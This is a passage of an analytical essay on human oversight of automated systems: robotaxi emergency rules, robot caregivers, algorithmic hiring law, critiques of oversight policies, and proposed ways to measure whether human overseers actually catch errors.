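Newsom signed the amended bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) does not list the ratio among the law's requirements. Companies must have enough communications capacity for peak demand and send local technicians to move stranded vehicles. Cities can seek up to $10,000 for a vehicle that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. Remote drivers must be in the United States, but this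 rule apparently does not cover remote assistants, some of whom help Waymo's cars from other countries, as Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) notes.

The final law fits the evidence on oversight better than the original bill because it specifies a result (the car must be out of the way) and lets companies work out how many people that takes. It offers less to passengers who want a human paying attention to their car.

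### Robot caregivers

The main rules for a robot caregiver do not require anyone to watch it through a camera. Ordinary product-safety law covers a robot that does chores. In the United States and the European Union, a robot that checks vital signs or manages medication may also count as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The maker then has to show that the device is safe, and human monitoring is one of several possible precautions.

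The EU comes closest to requiring human oversight of robot caregivers. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, calls for a supervisory function on autonomous mobile machines "where relevant", so that a person can receive information from the machine remotely and stop it. But the regulation excludes many household appliances, so it may not cover a robot sold for the home. The EU's AI Act could also apply if the robot were a medical device that needed outside certification. Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk. Either a remote operator or a relative with an alarm and an off switch might satisfy this requirement.

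Care law mostly regulates care providers and their staff, so a family that buys a robot for a parent may fall outside it. Laws on cameras in care have tended to permit them under conditions instead of requiring them. Illinois, for example, lets nursing-home residents install a camera in their own room if everyone who shares the room consents.

Privacy law makes constant monitoring harder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts what people do purely within their household, but not a company whose employee looks into the house. Images of someone taking medicine can be health data, which the company usually needs explicit consent to process. The company must also collect no more data than its purpose requires. It would have to explain why an operator needs to see the living room all day when a fall sensor might do. The arrangement that made 48 per cent of Americans feel better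 in 2017 would need a good legal justification in Europe, and the resident, not just the relative who bought the robot, would have to agree to it.

### Hiring

Interviews after initial screening do not help applicants whom the program has already rejected, and several laws treat that rejection as a decision in itself.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Do later interviews satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
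| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Not for rejected applicants, unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to hiring from December 2027 | Not by themselves |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | They don't replace the required audit and notice |
| California privacy rules | Compliance due by January 2027 | Not for rejected applicants |
| California civil-rights rules | In force | They are no defence to discrimination |

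Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary to enter into a contract, or if the decision is authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

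Employers have some room to use the contract exception. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 describe an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which may need fully automated screening to produce a shortlist. An employer with 60 applications would find that need hard to show. Even the first employer must give rejected applicants a way to reach a human, so interviewing the shortlisted applicants doesn't by itself meet its obligations. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

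#### When a score is the decision

An employer might avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "reject" after reading the program's score. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would lack legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would owe them nothing under Article 22.

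The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies to a company that sells scores to employers. If recruiters nearly always reject people below a certain score, the score may count as the decision, even with a person's name on the rejection letter. The court didn't define "draws strongly", so it is unclear how much influence is too much. The score would likely count as the decision if recruiters followed it as closely as participants in the University of Washington experiment followed their program. That would be much less likely if a recruiter read the whole application and often disagreed with the score.

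The AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so its human oversight requirements in Article 14 apply to screening as well as the final choice. The software must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An interviewer who sees only the shortlist can't reverse a rejection, so interviews alone would not be enough. The Act doesn't clearly require a person to read every rejected application, and an employer might comply by having trained staff check a sample and reopen doubtful cases. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027.

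#### American rules

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, doesn't require a human to take part in hiring decisions. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. These duties apply even if people interview the candidates afterwards. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters treat the score as one minor factor, which outsiders will find hard to check.

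California's privacy regulations have a similar threshold but say more precisely what the human must do. They cover technology that makes significant decisions, including hiring decisions, without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose program rejects applicants without human review is covered by the rules but may not need to add a person. It must notify applicants, explain the decision on request, and normally let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

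California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to software that makes or assists employment decisions, with no exception for human involvement. Employers must keep related records for four years. A rejected applicant can sue over biased screening whether or not other people got interviews.

California has been more willing to require human involvement in decisions about employees than in decisions about job applicants. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated management, in October 2025, but a 2026 law bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers. That law does not give equivalent protection to applicants rejected by a program.

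## Designing oversight that people accept and that works

Human oversight can reassure people without catching many errors, and there are serious arguments that it is sometimes still worth having. Crootof and colleagues treat correcting errors as only one of the jobs a human may do in an automated decision. The human may also keep things going when the system fails, give reasons for the outcome, protect the dignity of the person affected or answer for the result. Someone who values those jobs could argue that a rejected applicant is owed a human decision-maker, even if the program would have been right just as often, because the decision would not be legitimate without human oversight.

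People may become less cautious because a human is overseeing the system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that the EU's AI Act relies on overseers both to reduce risks and to build trust, so that more people and organisations adopt AI. If the overseers reduce few risks, the trust is misplaced and more people use a system that can harm them.

### Does a human overseer excuse a bad system?

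The best-known argument against relying on human overseers is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Of the 41 policy documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that staff could depart from the algorithm's advice, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. All three approaches assume that people can recognise a bad recommendation, but Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but frequently did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing.

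His other objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency with doubts about an algorithm adds a human reviewer, which seems to resolve the doubts, and goes ahead. When something goes wrong, it can blame the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

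Green finds the same evasion in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, so the court needed to ask whether this one was accurate and fair enough to do so, which the judge's discretion could not establish.

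The first objection looks a little weaker than it did in 2021, since the Colorado social workers made good use of an algorithm without following it blindly. Green calls it an open question how good oversight could become. The second objection applies even if overseers do their job well. A perfect overseer would remove the system's mistakes but couldn't stop an agency from using it for something the agency shouldn't be doing at all, and removing the mistakes would make the system harder to oppose.

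### The person nearest the machine

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect a technology by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and a substitute reading misled them. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Newspapers blamed human error, meaning the operators' error rather than the designers' or managers'.

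Certification rules can attribute a failure to the human overseer alone. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot can't recover in that time, only the pilot has officially failed. A rule that gave standby drivers a fixed number of seconds to respond could have the same effect.

Soon after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could face charges. The operator was partly to blame, since her phone was streaming a television show. But Uber had designed her job and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. Elish questions whether it was reasonable to give anyone that role.

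Her argument poses a problem for the idea that people want a human present so that someone is responsible. A company can cheaply provide someone to blame by employing an hourly worker, and the public may not notice that the people who chose the software no longer answer for it.

People don't always blame the operator for an accident. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press attributed them to the computer. The technicians' screens had wrongly indicated that no dose had been delivered, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. This suggests that a company can give overseers some protection by recording what they could see, which controls they had and how long they had to act. Such a record makes it harder to blame them for things they could not have prevented.

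### Better institutions or better-equipped overseers

Green would replace the simple requirement that a human oversee the algorithm with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. The algorithm should play a smaller part the more a decision depends on judging individual circumstances, and also if it hasn't passed rigorous tests. If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. An elected body would review the results in public, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve surveillance technology under a 2018 ordinance. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking how staff used the algorithm.

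This would put responsibility back on the people who choose the technology. Public approval is a poor test of whether oversight works, though. Americans supported a standby driver in 2017 without hearing how often one would prevent a crash, and the Minneapolis debate over monitors was at least as much about jobs. So the experiments need to come before the vote. Green was writing about governments. Private employers and robot makers have no council to persuade, so a regulator would have to demand the evidence from them.

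Another reply is to give overseers a job they can do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy.
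- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action, carry it out and keep their attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Each arrangement from the 2017 survey is weak on a different one of these conditions. A camera operator with no way to direct the robot or send help lacks causal power. An interviewer who sees only the shortlist has no epistemic access to the rejections. The standby driver's problem is self-control. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example, in which overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering.

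They also argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If they are right, the conditions can also be used to identify moral crumple zones. Someone who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm shouldn't take the blame for it, whatever their job title.

Overseers' good intentions depend partly on how the employer organises the work. A human resources manager whose task is to invite the best candidates may be reluctant to invite people the program ranked lower, even to correct an unfair ranking, so Sterz and colleagues warn against making one person responsible for both selection and fairness. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but if only overrides require a report, they have a reason to agree with the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that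 overriding must not harm their careers, as it will if managers judge staff by the number of cases they get through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, recommends making the work meaningful, since an interface can't stop someone from doing it badly on purpose.

Oversight requirements can easily become a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of possible items, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Uber could have met both requirements before its fatal crash in Tempe. The alternative, which Green also favors, is to test whether the overseer reduces the risk in practice. Crootof and colleagues similarly recommend regulating the whole system of human and machine instead of just adding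 a person to it.

The two camps are closer than they first appear, since they differ mostly over what to assume before anyone has tested whether oversight works. Green would assume it doesn't until someone proves it does. That seems right when human oversight is the main reason for allowing the system, as with a screening program nobody would trust by itself, but too strict when the system has already passed its own safety tests and the human is an additional safeguard.

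### Hiring: checking the rejected applications

The numbers in the next three cases are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer, 100 of them are suitable, and a program selects 100 applicants for interviews.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the program | 60 | 40 |
| Rejected by the program | 40 | 860 |

The program looks excellent to the employer because six in ten people on its shortlist are suitable, compared with one in ten applicants overall, and good interviewers can remove the 40 who are not. But the interviewers never meet the 40 suitable people among the 900 the program rejected. An employer with only a few vacancies loses very little by missing them, so it has no strong reason to look for them. The loss falls on the applicants, many of whom feared this when they said that a program would overlook qualities that don't show up on paper.

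Someone could read all 900 rejected applications, which would take 75 hours at five minutes each. A random sample is much cheaper. The chance that a sample of 65 contains at least one suitable applicant is about

1 − (860/900)^65 ≈ 95%

and reading it takes under five and a half hours. If the reader recognised only half of the suitable applicants, the sample would have to be about twice as large, or roughly 130.

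A sample of this size can show the employer that the program is missing good people, but on average it would include only about 3 of the 40. The estimate is also imprecise, since finding 3 suitable people in 65 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 115 among the 900. The employer should therefore combine samples from many vacancies and decide in advance what to do if the count is too high, such as lowering the program's cut-off or reading every rejection. Inviting only the three applicants found, without changing the process, would do little to fix the problem.

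The reader should not know what the program decided. People tend to look for evidence that fits a score they have already seen, so Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the score only after the reader has reached a view. The employer could remove the scores and mix the 65 rejected applications with 35 that passed, which would also show whether the reader was approving everybody. Someone other than the manager filling the vacancy should read the applications.

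Two other checks are worth adding because they find different people. Reading the applications just below the cut-off will recover more suitable applicants per hour if the program's scores are at all accurate, but it will miss anyone the program scored far too low. Letting rejected applicants ask for a human review can reach those people but, as Green notes of such rights in general, the person harmed has to know about the review and ask for it. If 5 per cent of the rejected applicants asked, and suitable ones were no more likely to ask than others, only 2 of the 40 suitable ones would get a review.

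None of these checks would reveal bias by itself, so the employer also has to compare pass rates between groups across many vacancies.

### Care: constant video, alerts or access by permission

Watching one robot at all times takes 168 hours a week. With a 40-hour working week, that is

168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time staff

for a single home, before holidays and sick leave. Few families could pay for this, and anyone who could might prefer to hire carers. A company would therefore almost certainly have each operator serve many homes, and an older person who needed help might have to wait.

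A simple model of a queue gives an idea of how long. Suppose that calls arrive at random, that they last 3 minutes on average but vary a good deal, and that one operator takes them in order. If the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before they answer is

wait = 3 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

| | Busy half the time | Busy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour | 10 | 16 |
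| Average wait | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Chance of waiting over 10 minutes | 9% | 41% |

Taking 60 per cent more calls makes the average wait four times as long. Idle time keeps the wait short, but a manager who sees in the first column that an operator is idle for half the day might well give them more homes.

Companies have better ways to save money than running operators close to their limit. If two operators shared one queue and were each busy 80 per cent of the time, the average wait would fall from 12 minutes to a little over 5. Putting urgent calls first would shorten the wait for those calls even more. If one call in ten were urgent and went to the front of a single operator's queue, urgent calls would wait 2.6 minutes on average, and routine calls would wait about a minute longer than the original 12. If the operator could also interrupt a routine call to answer an urgent one,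 the average urgent wait would fall to about 16 seconds. Both methods of putting urgent calls first require a system that can reliably distinguish an urgent call, such as one about a fall, from a routine one, such as a question about laundry.

How calls begin matters as much as how quickly the operator answers, and it also determines how much privacy the resident gives up.

| | Constant video | Alerts | Access by permission |
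|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a call | The operator notices something | A sensor or the robot detects something | The resident asks for help or approves a session |
| What it can catch | Anything on camera, if the operator is looking | Falls, missed doses, a robot that is stuck | Problems the resident knows about |
| What it misses | Events off camera or during a lapse of attention | Mistakes the robot doesn't recognise | Emergencies in which the resident can't respond |
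| Loss of privacy | Almost total | Limited to alerts | Chosen by the resident |

Constant video covers the most in theory, but it relies on someone watching an uneventful living room, and it is the most intrusive of the three methods. Access by permission, roughly how the NEO household robot works, is the most respectful but fails when the resident is unconscious or confused. Alerts avoid both problems, but operators may stop hurrying to respond if most alerts are false. If a resident falls twice a year and the sensor also gives a false alarm once a week, only 2 of the year's 54 alerts are real.

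A sensible arrangement would combine the last two. The camera would stay off by default. When an alert came in, the operator would first speak to the resident, which would settle most false alarms without anyone looking into the house. If the resident didn't answer within, say, two minutes, the camera would come on, under conditions the resident had agreed to beforehand. The resident could also call the operator at any time. Medication errors need a separate check, such as a dispenser that a pharmacist fills and that records each dose, because a robot that has misread a label won't raise an alert about it.

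No survey discussed so far has asked whether people would find this more or less acceptable than a permanent camera. The 48 per cent who felt better in 2017 were responding to an operator who could watch at all times, and some of them may have felt better because of that. Others, including some of the 20 per cent who felt worse, might be more accepting if the camera were usually off. A company could test this with a vignette experiment before building anything.

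### Vehicles: who can act in time

People who say they want a human in a driverless car may fear a crash that nobody can stop, being stranded, or being alone in a machine they don't understand. A person in the driver's seat can help with all three, but so can a combination of cheaper arrangements that each handle one or two.

| Arrangement | Fear it answers | Failure it can prevent | Failure it leaves |
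|---|---|---|---|
| Standby driver | Nobody can take control | The car misreads the road and the driver is watching | The same misreading when the driver isn't watching |
| Attendant without controls | Being alone, or not knowing what to do | Trouble in the cabin, such as a sick passenger or an open door | Almost every driving error |
| Remote assistance | Being stranded | A long delay when the car can't work out how to continue | Sudden dangers, and errors the car doesn't notice |
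| Automatic safe stop | The car carrying on after a fault | A crash after a fault the car detects or a lost connection | Undetected errors, and the hazard of a stopped car |

Attendants in driverless vehicles have the largest gap between how much they reassure people and how much they protect them. An employee in the passenger seat might greatly reassure a nervous rider but can't steer around a pedestrian. It is fine for a company to employ attendants if it describes the job honestly and doesn't count them as a safeguard against crashes.

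The time available to prevent a failure is a good guide to who or what should handle it. In the last few seconds before a collision, only automatic emergency braking, of the kind Uber had disabled in Tempe, is reliable, because remote help would come too late and a person in the car may not be paying attention. The emergency braking should share as little as possible with the main driving system, because two systems that rely on the same sensor can miss the same pedestrian. A remote assistant can help when the car has stopped safely and there are minutes to spare, and a local technician can help when the car has to be moved by hand.

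A standby driver makes the most sense early in testing, when frequent mistakes by the software keep the driver alert. Once the software makes only one mistake a year, the driver is close to useless as a monitor, although the public may feel the same about having one there. California follows this logic by requiring a safety driver for a heavy vehicle's first 500,000 test miles, though a threshold based on error rate would fit it better than one based on distance.

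In a 2026 survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something went wrong. A button that makes the car pull over at the next safe place would partly meet that wish. It would give passengers some control without requiring them to watch the road, and blind passengers could use it. It wouldn't satisfy people who want to steer, and passengers would sometimes press it for no good reason, but letting everyone in the car stop it is worth some unnecessary stops.

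### What a designer should measure

Companies should first measure **acceptance among the reluctant**, because a safeguard that comforts existing customers may win over hardly anyone else. The useful figure is the share of people who would accept the service only with the safeguard, minus the share who would accept it only without. In 2017, 59 per cent of Americans were not interested in a robot caregiver and 41 per cent were. If a monitor won over a tenth of the first group and put off a tenth of the second, interest would rise by less than 2 percentage points. Companies should also tell people what the overseer can and can't do before asking whether they would accept the service, since people who accept it under a false impression may change their minds after the first accident. For vehicles, the survey has to include pedestrians and cyclists as well as possible passengers.

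**Error detection** is best measured with planted errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents on programming tasks, where the agents' work contained a blatant defect, a hidden defect or none. It measured separately how carefully people thought they had checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect. Only the last measures protection against errors, although questionnaires and activity logs are much easier to collect.

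False alarms need counting too. Suppose that one overseer flags 90 per cent of errors but also half of all sound decisions, while another flags 70 per cent of errors and 5 per cent of sound decisions. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure of the ability to tell the two apart:

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of sound decisions flagged)

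Here z converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0. The first overseer scores 1.28 and the second 2.17. The second is the better judge but is more reluctant to raise an alarm, and should catch nearly 99 per cent of errors if willing to flag as many sound decisions as the first. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would be enough to estimate a score to within about half a point either way. That is precise enough to distinguish these two overseers, but not to detect a slight decline in a score.

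Overseers' skills are likely to decline when a machine does the work for them. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with a very good automated checker caught 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker worked, but 21.5 per cent when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8 and 75.0 per cent.

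Overseers should take some of their tests with the machine's help switched off. Other industries already require practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A remote vehicle operator could practise in a simulator, and a care operator could respond to staged falls in a mock home.

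**Response time** should be measured from when the problem begins, not from when an alarm sounds. Otherwise the delay before the alarm is left out, and the slowest responses can look like the fastest. Averages can also hide long waits. If nine calls are each answered in 1 minute and a tenth in 41, the average is 5 minutes, but the tenth may be for someone who has fallen. A company should report how many people waited longer than was safe, including during power cuts and other surges in calls.

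**The rate of justified overrides** is more informative than the number of overrides. Some official guidance on "meaningful" oversight treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the machine too often, but an overseer of an accurate machine should agree nearly always. Imagine a program that gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and two reviewers who each override 50:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
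|---|---|---|
| Overrides that were justified | 40 | 10 |
| Program's errors missed | 10 | 40 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 10 | 40 |
| Total errors left | 20 | 80 |

Two reviewers can have the same override rate even though one removes more than half of the errors and the other adds 30. Telling them apart requires knowing which decisions were right. That is difficult in hiring, where nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so an employer would need planted cases or an independent panel. Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, since reviewers can introduce a bias that the program did not have.

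One design question is **whether the people a system judges, watches or carries can reach someone with authority**. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system, and argues that the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand, question and change it. People seem to agree, since respondents in the British visa experiment valued the right of appeal more than human involvement.

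An organisation can test its complaints process by sending in complaints of its own. It might submit a job application with qualifications that the hiring program is known to misread, or have a volunteer ask a care robot's operator to turn off the camera. It would then record how many of these requests reached a person who could change the outcome, how long that took and how often the person changed it. It should also find out how many real users knew they could complain, because a low number of complaints may only mean that people didn't know how to make one.
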